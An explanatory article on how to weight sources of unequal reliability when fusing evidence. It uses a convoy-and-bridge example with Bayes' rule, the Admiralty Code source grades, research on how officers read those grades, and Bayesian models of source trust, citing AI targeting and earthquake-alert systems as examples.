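# Weighting sources of unequal reliability when AI systems combine evidence for action

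## What evidence fusion is and why sources need different weights

Evidence fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is true. Engineers more often call it data fusion or information fusion. They worked on it long before the current generation of AI, mostly for armed forces that had to turn radar echoes, intercepted signals and human reports into a single picture. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for a US defence research committee, defines it as the "association, correlation, and combination" of data to better estimate where things are, what they are and what threat they pose. Association means working out which reports concern the same object. For example, a system that receives two messages about a blocked bridge must establish that both concern the same bridge before it combines them.

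*Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a 2004 conference paper by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, sorts fusion into levels: signals, individual objects, relations between objects, and consequences for one's own plans. For a camera above a river bridge, these might be a patch of pixels, a truck, a truck lying across both lanes, and a convoy that will arrive late. People's reports usually enter at a higher level, since a passer-by would report that the bridge is blocked, not supply pixels.

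One reason to fuse evidence is statistical. In a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Newman and Mitzel explain that several independent observations give a better estimate than any one of them. They add that a system that processes each sensor separately usually discards data it marks as corrupted, although those data can often reinforce or contradict what other sensors detect.

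AI systems now fuse evidence on a large scale. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, draws on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven merges these into one display, where commanders previously consulted eight or nine systems, and proposes which unit should strike a target and with what. From late 2024 the platform included Anthropic's language model Claude, which could generate and rank lists of targets, but by May 2026 the military had turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill,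 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones works on a much shorter timescale. A phone's accelerometer, the motion sensor that registers when someone turns the screen, can pick up the first waves of an earthquake. The system compares signals from many phones and then warns people in the path of stronger shaking, according to Harvard's earth and planetary sciences department (Harvard EPS, 2026). A single shaking phone is poor evidence because someone may have dropped it, but thousands that start shaking together are much stronger evidence. Over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and delivered alerts in 98 countries, according to *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025).

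A language model that answers from retrieved documents is also fusing evidence. A program searches the web or an archive and places the best-matching passages in the model's input, and the model writes one answer from them. The passages often disagree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from web search in which the top results for the height of Mount Everest included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The designer of a conventional fusion program can write down how much each source counts, but any weighting a language model does happens inside the network and isn't specified in a line of code.

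### Crowdsourced, allied and sensor reports

Crowdsourced reports come from members of the public, by text message, app or social media post. There may be thousands of senders, and the recipient usually knows nothing about their track records. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the crisis-mapping platform Ushahidi collected messages from people there, and responders used them to decide where to send help. The United States Institute of Peace (2010), which commissioned a study of the effort, listed verifying and triaging the large volume of reports among the effort's most significant challenges. People monitored and sorted the messages by hand. Sending someone to check each location would have used the resources that the reports were meant to direct.

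Allied reports come from a partner organisation, such as another country's intelligence service or another aid agency. Secrecy, more than volume, makes them hard to check. Intelligence services restrict access to their own work to protect sources, methods and analytical procedures, a practice White calls "compartmentation". The recipient gets a conclusion and perhaps a grade, but not the material needed to check it. Asking for more takes time, and the partner may refuse.

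Sensor reports come from instruments: cameras, radars, accelerometers, and the software that turns their signals into labels such as "vehicle" or "blocked". Checking a report generally means pointing another instrument at the same place, but that instrument may be hours away or may not exist. Sometimes waiting for a check would defeat the purpose of the report. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that Android's system detected the magnitude 6.2 earthquake of 2025 near Marmara Ereğlisi, Türkiye, 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted over 16 million users. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, but people close to the source had only a few seconds, which the system would have used up by waiting for independent confirmation.

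The categories overlap (a phone is a sensor that belongs to a member of the public), and time pressure applies to all of them. Military doctrine has long used the term "combat information" for unevaluated data that go straight to a commander because they are too perishable, or the situation too critical, for normal processing. AI has raised the pace. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer in Harper's report, an average of about one every four minutes. Staff work in parallel and may have prepared many targets beforehand, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on one target, but it does give an idea of how many separate checks thorough verification would require.

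### The bridge example and Bayes' rule

Suppose a relief convoy must know whether a bridge on its route is blocked. The bridge is blocked one day in ten, so the prior probability, before any report arrives, is 0.10. Three sources, each of which is sometimes wrong, then report "blocked": a member of the public, a partner agency, and a camera with a classifier, which is software that labels each image "blocked" or "open".

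| Source of the report "blocked" | Probability of the report if the bridge is blocked | Probability of the report if it is open | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a blockage after this report alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Partner agency | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Camera classifier | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.67 |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, so each entry in that column is the second column divided by the third. A ratio of 1 means that the report is worthless as evidence, because it would turn up just as often either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

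odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. One public report multiplies the odds by 3, making them 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3/12, or 0.25. The camera, the best of the three sources, makes them 18 to 9 on its own, which is a probability of 0.67 and leaves a one-in-three chance that the bridge is open. If the three sources err independently of one another, their ratios multiply to 3 × 8 × 18 = 432. The odds become 432 to 9, which is a probability of 0.98 and leaves about a one-in-fifty chance that the bridge is open.

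The Central Intelligence Agency once tried this formula on intelligence problems. Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, describes the method in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer kept the running odds. If a foreign army's move to a border seemed twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the analyst entered 2/1. Part of the appeal was that some research suggested people are better at appraising one piece of evidence than at adding up many. Critics in the agency objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Defenders answered that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but less visibly.

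Differences between likelihood ratios matter most when sources conflict. Suppose the public and the partner report "blocked" while the camera classifier outputs "open". That output has a probability of 0.10 if the bridge is blocked and 0.95 if it is open, a ratio of about 0.105. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3 × 8 × 0.105, or roughly 2.5, which puts the probability of a blockage at 0.22. A majority vote would instead conclude, two to one, that the bridge is blocked. Li and colleagues say the biggest shortcoming of voting and averaging is that both assume all sources are equally reliable. In their example about the height of Everest, the most frequent answer was 29,035 feet, but the correct answer was 29,029.

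Specialised fusion software has had the same fault. Most common methods of combining evidence treat all sources as equally reliable, which Llinas and colleagues call an "optimistic assumption". A designer can instead discard poor data, adjust the data for reliability before combining them, or change the combination rule itself. The feasible options depend on how much the designer knows about the sources. The designer may have a reliability figure for each source, only a ranking, or only the knowledge that some sources are reliable, without knowing which. The bridge example is a very favourable case because it gives two exact probabilities for each source.

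### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability such as 0.98 is useful only if the system stating it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. When a well-calibrated system gives a 0.98 probability that the bridge is blocked, the bridge should be blocked about 98 times in 100. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help to the convoy, for example by answering 0.10 every morning on a road where the bridge is blocked one day in ten. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish blocked days from open ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecaster who always answers 0.10 scores 0.09 in the long run, while one who follows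 the camera, stating 0.67 after "blocked" and 0.01 after "open", scores about 0.04. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecast of 0.98 has a squared error of 0.0004 when the bridge is blocked and 0.96 when it is open.

### What a weight must reflect

A source's weight depends most obviously on its accuracy, which takes two numbers to describe: the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues define the weight as a single quantity that reflects the source's probability of providing trustworthy information. This is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish missing a blockage from reporting one that isn't there. When the event is rare, false alarms reduce the reliability of a "blocked" label more than misses do. If the camera's detection rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, its likelihood ratio drops only from 18 to 16. If fog instead raises its false-alarm rate from 0.05 to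 0.15, the ratio drops from 18 to 6, and the probability of a blockage after a "blocked" label falls from 0.67 to 0.40.

An analyst who thinks a claim improbable also tends to think its source unreliable. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who claimed in 1962 to have seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Analysts who could not believe that the Soviet Union would do anything so foolish had little reason to believe the refugees. An analyst who reasons this way counts the claim's improbability twice, in the prior and in the weight given to the source. This is one reason to judge a source's reliability (how often its reports of a given kind are right) from its record and access, separately from the content of the report, as the NATO grading system called the Admiralty Code does.

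Sources are dependent when a link between them makes their errors occur together. Two members of the public who each saw the bridge raise the probability to 0.50. If the second is only repeating what the first one posted, the probability should stay at 0.25, and a program that multiplies for both reports counts the same evidence twice. Given ten copies of one post, that program would put the probability above 0.999. Sources can also err together without copying. One of only three false alarms from the Android system occurred when a different alert made many phones vibrate, according to a passage from Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025), as quoted in a forum thread on *Android Earthquake Alerts*. Although the phones were separate devices with working sensors, together they provided little more evidence at that moment than one phone would have. A truck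 that has stalled just short of the bridge could similarly fool both the passer-by and the camera.

Sources may also have a motive to deceive. White's lexicon defines deception as measures that mislead an enemy through "manipulation, distortion or falsification of evidence", which covers signals that imitate real ones as well as human lies. Someone who wants the convoy to turn back will report "blocked" whatever the state of the bridge, so that person's report has a likelihood ratio of 1. If one in five public reporters is such a person and nobody can tell which, the ratio for a public report falls from 3 to about 1.9, and the probability that the bridge is blocked after one report falls from 0.25 to 0.17. A good record is only partial protection, because a source can be truthful for years and then lie when it has something to gain.

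Age weakens even an accurate and honest report. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. As Zlotnick points out, no analyst would treat a government's assurance as permanent, because governments reconsider. Physical facts change too, and according to Klare, outdated maps are part of the preliminary explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. In the bridge example, suppose the camera image is a day old and there is an even chance that conditions have changed so much that only the prior still applies. The probability is then halfway between 0.67 and 0.10, about 0.38, and the camera's likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 5.6. The rate of decay depends on the claim. A report of a collapsed span may hold for months, and a report of a stalled truck for an hour. Zlotnick suggested that analysts might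 estimate this rate when an item first arrives, which would save them from repeatedly rechecking all their old evidence.

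## How intelligence services grade sources and reports

Under the Admiralty Code, an intelligence officer grades each report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). NATO later made it a standard, and the US Army and many other organisations use the same two scales or similar ones.

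| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The officer must decide the two grades separately. The letter is based on the source's record. NATO's 2003 standard describes an A source as "tried and trusted" and an E source as one that has proved unworthy of any confidence. The number is based on comparing the report with everything else known about the subject. For a 1, the information must come from a different source than the existing information on the same subject. A 5 means that the report contradicts earlier information or breaks sharply with an established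 pattern. An officer can therefore write A5 when a trusted source reports something that nearly all other evidence contradicts, and E1 when a known liar reports something that several other people have seen. Grading separately helps keep officers from discrediting a source because a claim sounds absurd, as in Zlotnick's story of the Cuban refugees.

An officer gives F to a source with no record and 6 to a report that can't be compared with any other information. These grades come last on the scales, but they are not the lowest. A stranger's first message on a subject that nobody else has covered is an F6. If a second source later describes the same thing, the number can change to 1, but the letter stays F until the stranger has a record.

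This is a problem for crowdsourced reports, because nearly every sender is new. If a thousand people wrote in about the bridge, almost all would get an F, so the convoy couldn't use the letter to tell them apart. An F also leaves out how reliable members of the public are as a group, which the convoy does know.

### From the officer to the analyst

Suppose a truck driver tells the partner agency that the bridge is blocked. An officer checks the driver's file, finds that nine of ten earlier reports were right, and grades the driver B. The officer then grades the report itself, using what else the agency knows and not the driver's record. Nobody else has reported a blockage, which rules out a 1, but it has rained for three days and the river often leaves debris on the road there. The officer gives the report a 2 and sends it on marked "B2".

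The convoy's analyst, who has never heard of the driver, sees one sentence and a two-character grade, which suggests that the report is probably right. The file stays with the agency, so the analyst doesn't know whether the nine good reports were about roads or fuel prices, or whether the driver saw the bridge or heard about it from a cousin. The analyst also can't tell how much the rain contributed to the 2, and an analyst who already knows about the rain may well count it twice.

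Some cybersecurity teams divide the work in much the same way. They store reports about hackers and malware in a program called OpenCTI, which uses the Admiralty letters as its default scale for reliability. Its documentation page *Reliability and Confidence* gives the example of a ransomware report from a commercial provider. The organisation has graded the provider B for reliability because it is right most of the time, and a cybercrime specialist reads the report and grades it 2 for credibility. A technical analyst uses both grades to conclude that the technical details are probably worth attention. Most teams don't use both grades, which the documentation calls an advanced practice that needs a mature, well-staffed organisation. OpenCTI's designers merged credibility into a single confidence level from 0 to 100, and many teams use only that.

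*Admiralty Scale*, a set of labels for the threat-sharing platform MISP, represents grade B as the tag `admiralty-scale:source-reliability="b"`. Software that recognises the tag can sort or filter by it, but the tag records no more of the officer's reasoning than the letter does.

Police forces have their own variants. In the British 3x5x2 system, a number from 1 to 3 describes the source, a letter from A to E mostly describes how the source came by the information, for example directly or at second hand, and a final code governs who may see it. The letter and number have the opposite roles in military grading, so a program that merges police and military reports has to translate the grades before comparing them. OpenCTI offers a similar scale, on which information can be "told", "induced", "deduced" or "witnessed". The analyst in the convoy example would have known about the cousin if the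 report had been graded on either scale.

### How officers assign the grades

Officers use few of the 36 possible combinations. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army field exercise with a computerised operations system. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises their results. Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of the grades officers assigned, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on) and 74% were B2, so the grades were little help in choosing between reports.

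Some clustering on the diagonal is reasonable. As Samet points out, when an officer knows nothing about a matter except who reported it, the best estimate of whether the report is true is how often that source has been right. In that case the 2 in "B2" only repeats the B, and an analyst or program that treats the two grades as separate evidence counts the source's record twice. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary, Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978), in *The structure of combat intelligence ratings*, found signs that graders use the source's reliability as a cue to the report's credibility, but not the other way round.

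The number also seems to be the harder grade to get right. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's own answers about one time in seven on the letter and about half the time on the number. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple steps brought no improvement. A source's record can largely determine the letter, whereas the number depends on a judgement about everything else that is known. Officers may not notice this difference. When Samet asked 37 army captains which was easier to rate, 18 chose the source and 19 the information.

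### How readers interpret them

Those captains were near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and Samet used them mainly to study what a grade conveys to its reader. They worked through a set of paper tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they filled in a grid, giving for each combination of grades (without F and 6) the probability that a report of an attack on their camp would prove true. These were their average answers:

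| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The captains gave the credibility number about twice as much weight as the reliability letter. One step down in credibility lowered the average probability they gave by 0.15, and one step down in reliability lowered it by 0.07. They gave an E1 report a probability of 0.75 and an A5 report only 0.38. In another task, each captain saw 100 pairs of reports, such as an A3 and a C1, and chose the one they thought more likely to be true. They picked the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

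Individual captains disagreed widely on what probabilities the words mean. Their answers for "fairly reliable" on its own ran from 0.40 to 0.80, as did their answers for "possibly true". They agreed on the order of the grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains' rankings. The code can therefore help an analyst who has time to check only one of two reports, but it is less useful to a fusion program, which needs a probability.

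Captains also contradicted themselves. Someone who thinks an A3 report is more likely to be true than a C1 report should give the A3 a higher probability when asked for numbers. Kelly and colleagues report that Samet found the answers ambiguous or inconsistent in a third of such cases. Ambiguous answers gave both reports the same probability, and inconsistent ones gave the higher probability to the report the captain had rejected. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. Samet found them fairly steady when they repeated a task after two weeks, so the contradictions seem to come from switching between ways of using the code.

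The captains also had trouble grading the source and the report separately, even though they had just reread the section of the army manual that requires it. When Samet asked how likely a report with a given letter was to have a given number, only 10 of the 37 answered as if the two grades were unrelated. In a final questionnaire, 24 said that they could not truly make the two judgements independently, and 21 wanted a single scale instead of two.

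Mismatched grades might be harder to interpret if a reader expects the two grades to match. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested this in two small experiments with a combined 57 participants, who twice judged how likely information with a given pair of grades was to be accurate. Their answers were more consistent for matched grades such as A1 and E5 than for mismatched grades such as A5 and E1. This seems natural, since the two grades in A5 suggest opposite conclusions about accuracy.

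Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six combinations of grades with no report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

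The larger study did not support the earlier finding, mainly because the two studies scored unsteadiness differently. People give A1 reports answers near 100 and E5 reports answers near 0, and two answers near the same end of a scale cannot be far apart. Someone who moves from 97 to 94 on an A1 looks steadier than someone who moves from 50 to 40 on an A5, even if both are equally unsure. The 2023 score therefore favoured matched grades. Kelly and colleagues used a score that mildly penalizes extreme answers. With this score, partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C5 had the lowest error in both groups, and perfectly matched grades had the highest error among the analysts. Rescoring the 2023 data gave similar results, with an average error of 0.20 for partly mismatched grades, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matched grades.

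Since the new score is biased in the opposite direction, it doesn't prove that matched grades are harder to read. A fairer test compares A5 and E1 with C3, because people put all three nearer the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 had the lowest error of the three (0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1), but only its difference from E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and say that settling the question would require a large study designed around this comparison.

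They also found that the wording of the question affects which grade people rely on. When asked how trustworthy the information was, participants mostly gave more weight to the letter, even though the question was about the information, not the source. When asked how accurate it was, the analysts rated E1 above A5, but the other comparisons showed no clear difference between the two scales. Samet's captains had relied much more on the number. Kelly and colleagues suggest this could be because Samet gave them plausible reports to judge, while the newer study showed only grades. A team designing a screen for analysts should probably ask about accuracy. Accuracy was also the only rating that predicted whether people would use the information for every combination tested and in both groups.

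The non-experts answered much as the analysts did, although only 13% of them had seen the scales before. The scales may be easy to learn. The analysts may also have had little special skill with them, since only 62% said they were familiar with the scales.

### Criticisms and proposed replacements

Most of Samet's captains blamed such problems on officers who cannot apply the scales properly. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, put more of the blame on the scales, partly because their wording is vague. The standard doesn't specify how often a "usually reliable" source must be right. The US Army's version, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, describes both C and D sources as having provided valid information in the past. An officer has "doubts" about a C source and "significant doubts" about a D source,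 so two careful officers could grade the same file differently.

Another complaint is that the letter takes no account of domain. A driver graded B for being right about roads may know nothing about troop movements, but all of that driver's reports carry the B. Samet had already suggested rating the same source's reliability separately for different kinds of information. The letter also takes no account of motive. An honest but careless source can get the same letter as a careful one who sometimes lies, and the US Army's description of an A source combines authenticity, trustworthiness and competency. A person who wants the convoy to turn back might have earned a high grade through accurate reports on matters in which they had no stake.

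Irwin and Mandel also object that grades 2 to 5 on the credibility scale describe how likely the information is to be true, while grade 1 describes how many sources support it. Samet asked how an officer should grade something highly improbable when a few sources confirm one another on it, which seems to qualify for both a 1 and a 5. Kelly and colleagues showed their participants a version that calls grade 1 "completely credible" rather than "confirmed", although they still describe confirmation by independent sources as a key factor in the grade.

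For a fusion system, this can lead to double counting. Suppose the partner agency has seen the public report of a blockage and considers it when grading its own report. With both reports, the probability of a blockage is 0.73. If the convoy's program accepts the agency's figure and then counts the public report again from its own inbox, it gets 0.89. The grade doesn't show which other reports the officer has already used, so the program can't detect the error.

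Irwin and Mandel propose flexible guidance that depends on the context, rather than one fixed grid, and list questions analysts might routinely ask about a piece of information. In the bridge example, analysts might ask whether the driver saw the blockage, when, and whether the driver gains anything if the convoy turns back. Samet made a more radical proposal, to give each report a single probability of being true, based on the source's record, other reports and the situation. The organisation would still record each source's reliability, to use when nothing else is known. Icard (2023, 2024) keeps a grid but makes it three by three, rating the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, so imprecise and dishonest sources no longer share a grade. Kelly and colleagues leave comparing the code with such alternatives to future studies, so it isn't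 yet clear that any of them would work better in practice.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a simple shared code in the meantime. Two characters are quick to write, they fit in any message format, and people who have never met tend to rank them in the same order. In Baker's exercise, officers omitted even those two characters from more than half of their reports, so a long questionnaire might well go unanswered in the field. Assessing the source and the content separately is also useful outside intelligence work. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Dealing with fake news* recommends it for social media, where nothing like peer review filters out false claims. A shared code could also use numbers instead of words. Samet cites a 1970 letter in which NATO military analysts argued for a numerical scale, partly because numbers are equally clear in every language and computers can use them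 directly.

### Turning the grades into numbers

A program that receives "B2" must convert the grade into numbers before it can combine the report with others. The simplest way is a fixed table, in which a designer might set "usually reliable" at 0.85. Samet's captains gave the same phrase an average of 0.73. The gap can be larger for D, "not usually reliable", which JC3IEDM, a data model for exchanging information between allied command systems, defines as less than 70% accurate over time. An officer who follows that definition could give a D to a source that is right 65% of the time, but the captains, who were given only the words, put a D at 0.36 on average. Any such table assumes that the officers who assign the letters have the same figures in mind as the designer.

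It also assumes that one figure can describe a source, and the bridge example shows why this is doubtful. If the partner agency reports every day, it is right on 89% of days, and an officer could reasonably grade it B on that record. Its "open" reports are right 98% of the time, but its "blocked" reports are right only 47% of the time, because blockages are rare and false alarms on the many open days add up. A program that assigned a probability of 0.85 to a blockage whenever this B source reported one would overstate the probability by almost a factor of two. Someone who reported "open" every day without looking would be right on 90% of days, more often than the agency, but would be no use to the convoy. A likelihood ratio depends on the source's detection rate and false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from the letter grade.

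The program must then combine the letter with the number. Multiplying them assumes that they are independent, which the evidence from graders contradicts. The captains' averages were 0.73 for a B alone and 0.79 for a 2 alone. Multiplying these gives 0.58, but the captains put a B2 report at 0.81, much closer to the figure for the 2 alone. If the officer derived the 2 from the B, it is better to count only one of them, but a program would need information on how the officer arrived at the grade.

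F and 6 do not belong on a numerical scale because they mean that the officer could not make a judgement. Samet left them out of the probability tasks for this reason. Software that treats later letters as worse will rank an unknown source (F) below one known to be unreliable (E). A designer who has data on similar sources can do better by giving an F source the average record of its group, as the convoy does with a report from a member of the public.

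## Turning a source's reliability into a numerical weight

Two sources with the same overall accuracy can need very different weights if their detection rates (also called hit rates) and false-alarm rates differ. For example, two cameras might each be tested on 100 images of a blocked bridge and 100 of an open one. If each labels 170 of the 200 correctly, both are 85% accurate, but one may output "blocked" much less often than the other.

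| | Cautious camera | Eager camera |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood ratio of "blocked" | 36 | 3.5 |
| Probability of a blockage after "blocked" | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood ratio of "open" | 0.29 | 0.028 |
| Probability of a blockage after "open" | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The cautious camera should get about ten times the weight of the eager one when it outputs "blocked", but its "open" is much weaker evidence. A source therefore needs a separate weight for each thing it can report. Programs often store the logarithm of the likelihood ratio so that they can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. In base 2, a "blocked" report adds 1.6 if it comes from a member of the public, 3.0 if it comes from the partner agency and 4.2 if it comes from the original camera classifier. The prior odds of 1 to 9 contribute −3.2. The total is 5.6, or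 odds of 48 to 1, the same as before.

Two rates per source can also overturn a vote. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give a formula for many independent sources with the same rates. If *n* of them report "blocked" and *m* report "open", then

odds after = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)ⁿ × (miss rate ÷ correct-"open" rate)ᵐ

For members of the public, the first bracket is 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3 and the second is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5, so one report of each kind multiplies the odds by 1.5. If twenty people write in and split ten to ten, the odds rise by a factor of 58 and the probability of a blockage is 0.87. The even split raises the odds because the convoy should expect about twelve of the twenty to say "blocked" if the bridge were blocked and about four if it were open, and ten is much closer to twelve. The difference between the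 two counts determines the result by itself only when a source is equally accurate on blocked and open days. In that case, 1,010 reports against 1,000 count for exactly as much as 10 against none.

A source's weight should also depend on how it errs. Haenni and Hartmann describe 21 models of a source, including a "yes-man" who always confirms the claim, a randomizer and an occasional liar. The yes-man has a perfect detection rate, but his reports are worthless because he also confirms every false claim. A source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, if the user knows it is always wrong. If a source never misses a blockage but raises some false alarms, a single report of "open" is enough to rule out a blockage.

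When there are more than two possible answers, even the two rates are not enough. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, show that one trust figure per source is enough only if the source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose one of ten bridges has collapsed and two scouts, each right 85% of the time, both name bridge 4. The first scout's errors fall evenly on the other nine bridges, so the report favours bridge 4 over bridge 5 by 0.85 ÷ (0.15 ÷ 9), or 51 to 1. The second scout errs only by confusing bridges 4 and 5, which look alike. The second scout's report therefore rules out the other eight bridges, but favours bridge 4 over bridge 5 by only 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7 to 1.

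### Updating the claim and the source together

Often the convoy doesn't know a source's error rates. When a stranger makes an unlikely claim, it seems reasonable to believe the claim a little more and the stranger a little less. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, derive both changes from one calculation. In their model, the user doesn't know whether a source is fully reliable and always reports the truth, or is a randomizer whose answers have no connection with the truth.

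Suppose a stranger says that the bridge is blocked. The prior probability of a blockage is 0.10, the stranger is equally likely to be truthful or random, and a random answerer would say "blocked" half the time. There are four cases:

| Bridge | Stranger | Probability of the case | Probability of saying "blocked" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Truthful | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Blocked | Random | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
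| Open | Truthful | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | Random | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The products add up to 0.30, the total probability of hearing "blocked". The bridge is blocked in the first two cases, so the probability that it is blocked is now 0.075 ÷ 0.30 = 0.25. The first case is the only one in which a truthful stranger says "blocked", so the probability that the stranger is truthful falls from 0.50 to 0.05 ÷ 0.30 = 0.17.

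In general, let *h* be the prior probability of the claim, *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that a random answerer would make the claim:

probability of the claim = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) ÷ (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

probability that the source is reliable = *hr* ÷ (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

The convoy must not use the new figure of 0.17 to discount the report that produced it. That would count the claim's improbability twice, a mistake the analysts who heard the Cuban refugees were tempted to make. The convoy should apply the lower trust to what the stranger says next on a different subject.

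The second formula implies that trust rises whenever *h* is greater than *a*, that is, when the claim is more likely to be true than a random answerer is to make it. If a random answerer would say "blocked" only one time in a hundred, the same report raises the probability of a blockage to 0.92 and trust in the stranger to 0.91. This is one reason a specific, unprompted report can deserve more weight than a "yes" to a leading question.

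Corroboration restores trust in a source. If a second and third independent stranger also say "blocked", the probability of a blockage rises from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.75, and trust in the first stranger rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and back to 0.50. People's judgements move in the same directions. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, ran two experiments with 100 participants each, who read that an economist was certain the stock market would crash within six months. Participants initially thought a crash unlikely (0.32 on average in the first experiment) and economists fairly reliable (0.60). After the prediction, they thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first recovered, even though that economist had said nothing further. It fell again when participants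 learned that all three had attended the same poorly regarded school. The experiments tested the direction of these changes, not whether people get the amounts right.

Hearing the claim again from the same stranger is usually worth less than hearing it from a second one. The repeated claim would raise the probability of a blockage to 0.36, while a second stranger's report would raise it to 0.50. There are exceptions, which Bovens and Hartmann found surprising. If *r* and *a* are both 0.2, two reports from one source raise the probability to 0.45, but one report from each of two sources raises it to only 0.36. Someone who answers at random and seldom says "blocked" is unlikely to say it twice, so the repetition is good evidence that the source is reliable. This holds only if the random answerer chooses afresh each time. A person who repeats a story to stay consistent gives the convoy no new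 evidence.

A second "yes" about a different matter can reduce confidence. Suppose police are at the bridge on 30% of blocked days and 10% of open ones, and the same is true of an ambulance, independently of the police. The convoy asks a stranger about each. The stranger has a 0.2 chance of being reliable and otherwise answers at random, saying "yes" nine times in ten. The first "yes" raises the probability of a blockage from 0.100 to 0.105, but the second lowers it to 0.102 because it mostly suggests that the stranger says "yes" regardless of the truth.

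A program that runs these updates one report at a time can easily go wrong. After the first "blocked", the two unknowns are linked: if the stranger is truthful, the bridge is certainly blocked. A program that keeps only the updated probabilities, 0.25 for "blocked" and 0.17 for "truthful", loses this link. After a second "blocked" from the same stranger, it puts the probability that the bridge is blocked at 0.32 instead of 0.36. With more reports, the result also depends on the order in which they arrive. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that keeping every report and recalculating from the original priors avoids these errors. But even the correct calculation can be too harsh, because the model assumes that a reliable source never errs. One contradiction between two reports from the same source therefore reduces trust in it to zero, even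 if the source is an honest driver who misjudged the bridge once.

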